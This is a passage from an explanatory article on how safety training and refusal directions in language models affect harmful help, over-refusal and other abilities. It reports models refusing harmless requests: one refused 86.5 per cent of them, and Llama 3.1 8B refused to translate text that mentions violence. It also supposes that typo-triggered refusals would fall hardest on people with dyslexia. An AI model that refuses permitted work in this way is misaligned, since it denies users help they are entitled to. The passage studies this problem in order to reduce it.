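A different remedy suggests that narrow training matters too. Azizi and colleagues gave models safety training at randomly chosen numbers of loops rather than always at the full number. With Huginn, a model designed for about 32 loops, this kept the rate of harmful help at or below 4 per cent for every number of loops from 1 to 32, compared with up to 19 per cent after standard safety training. It did not reduce accuracy at the full number of loops. Varying the number of loops during safety training made refusals more robust, and varying the spelling might do the same.

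### The cost of refusing too much

Developers could also make a model refuse at the slightest sign of harm. This would catch more misspelled harmful requests but also block more harmless ones, a mistake known as over-refusal. When Joad and colleagues strengthened any of the refusal directions, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together.

Standard safety training had a similar effect on one of the models that Azizi and colleagues tested. It made the model safe at one loop, but only because the model then refused 86.5 per cent of harmless requests.

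Weakening refusal in general is a poor way to correct over-refusal. Maskey and colleagues studied cases in which Llama 3.1 8B refused a legitimate task because of the text involved, for example refusing to translate a sentence that mentions violence. Removing the general refusal direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent but reduced over-refusals by less. The cosine similarity between this direction and the average direction for over-refusal was only about 0.41, and the over-refusal direction varied from task to task. Adjusting the hidden states separately for each task eliminated over-refusal in their test and preserved more of the correct refusals.

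Safety examples can also affect other abilities. In an experiment by Ettinger and colleagues, adding them to a basic training mixture lowered a model's score on a programming test from 23 to 14. Adding examples of following precise instructions instead lowered it almost as much, to 15, so the loss may have had little to do with safety.

A model that treated typos as a warning sign would refuse harmless requests more often when they were misspelled than when the same requests were spelled correctly. This over-refusal would mainly affect people who make many typos, including some with dyslexia and some writing in a second language.
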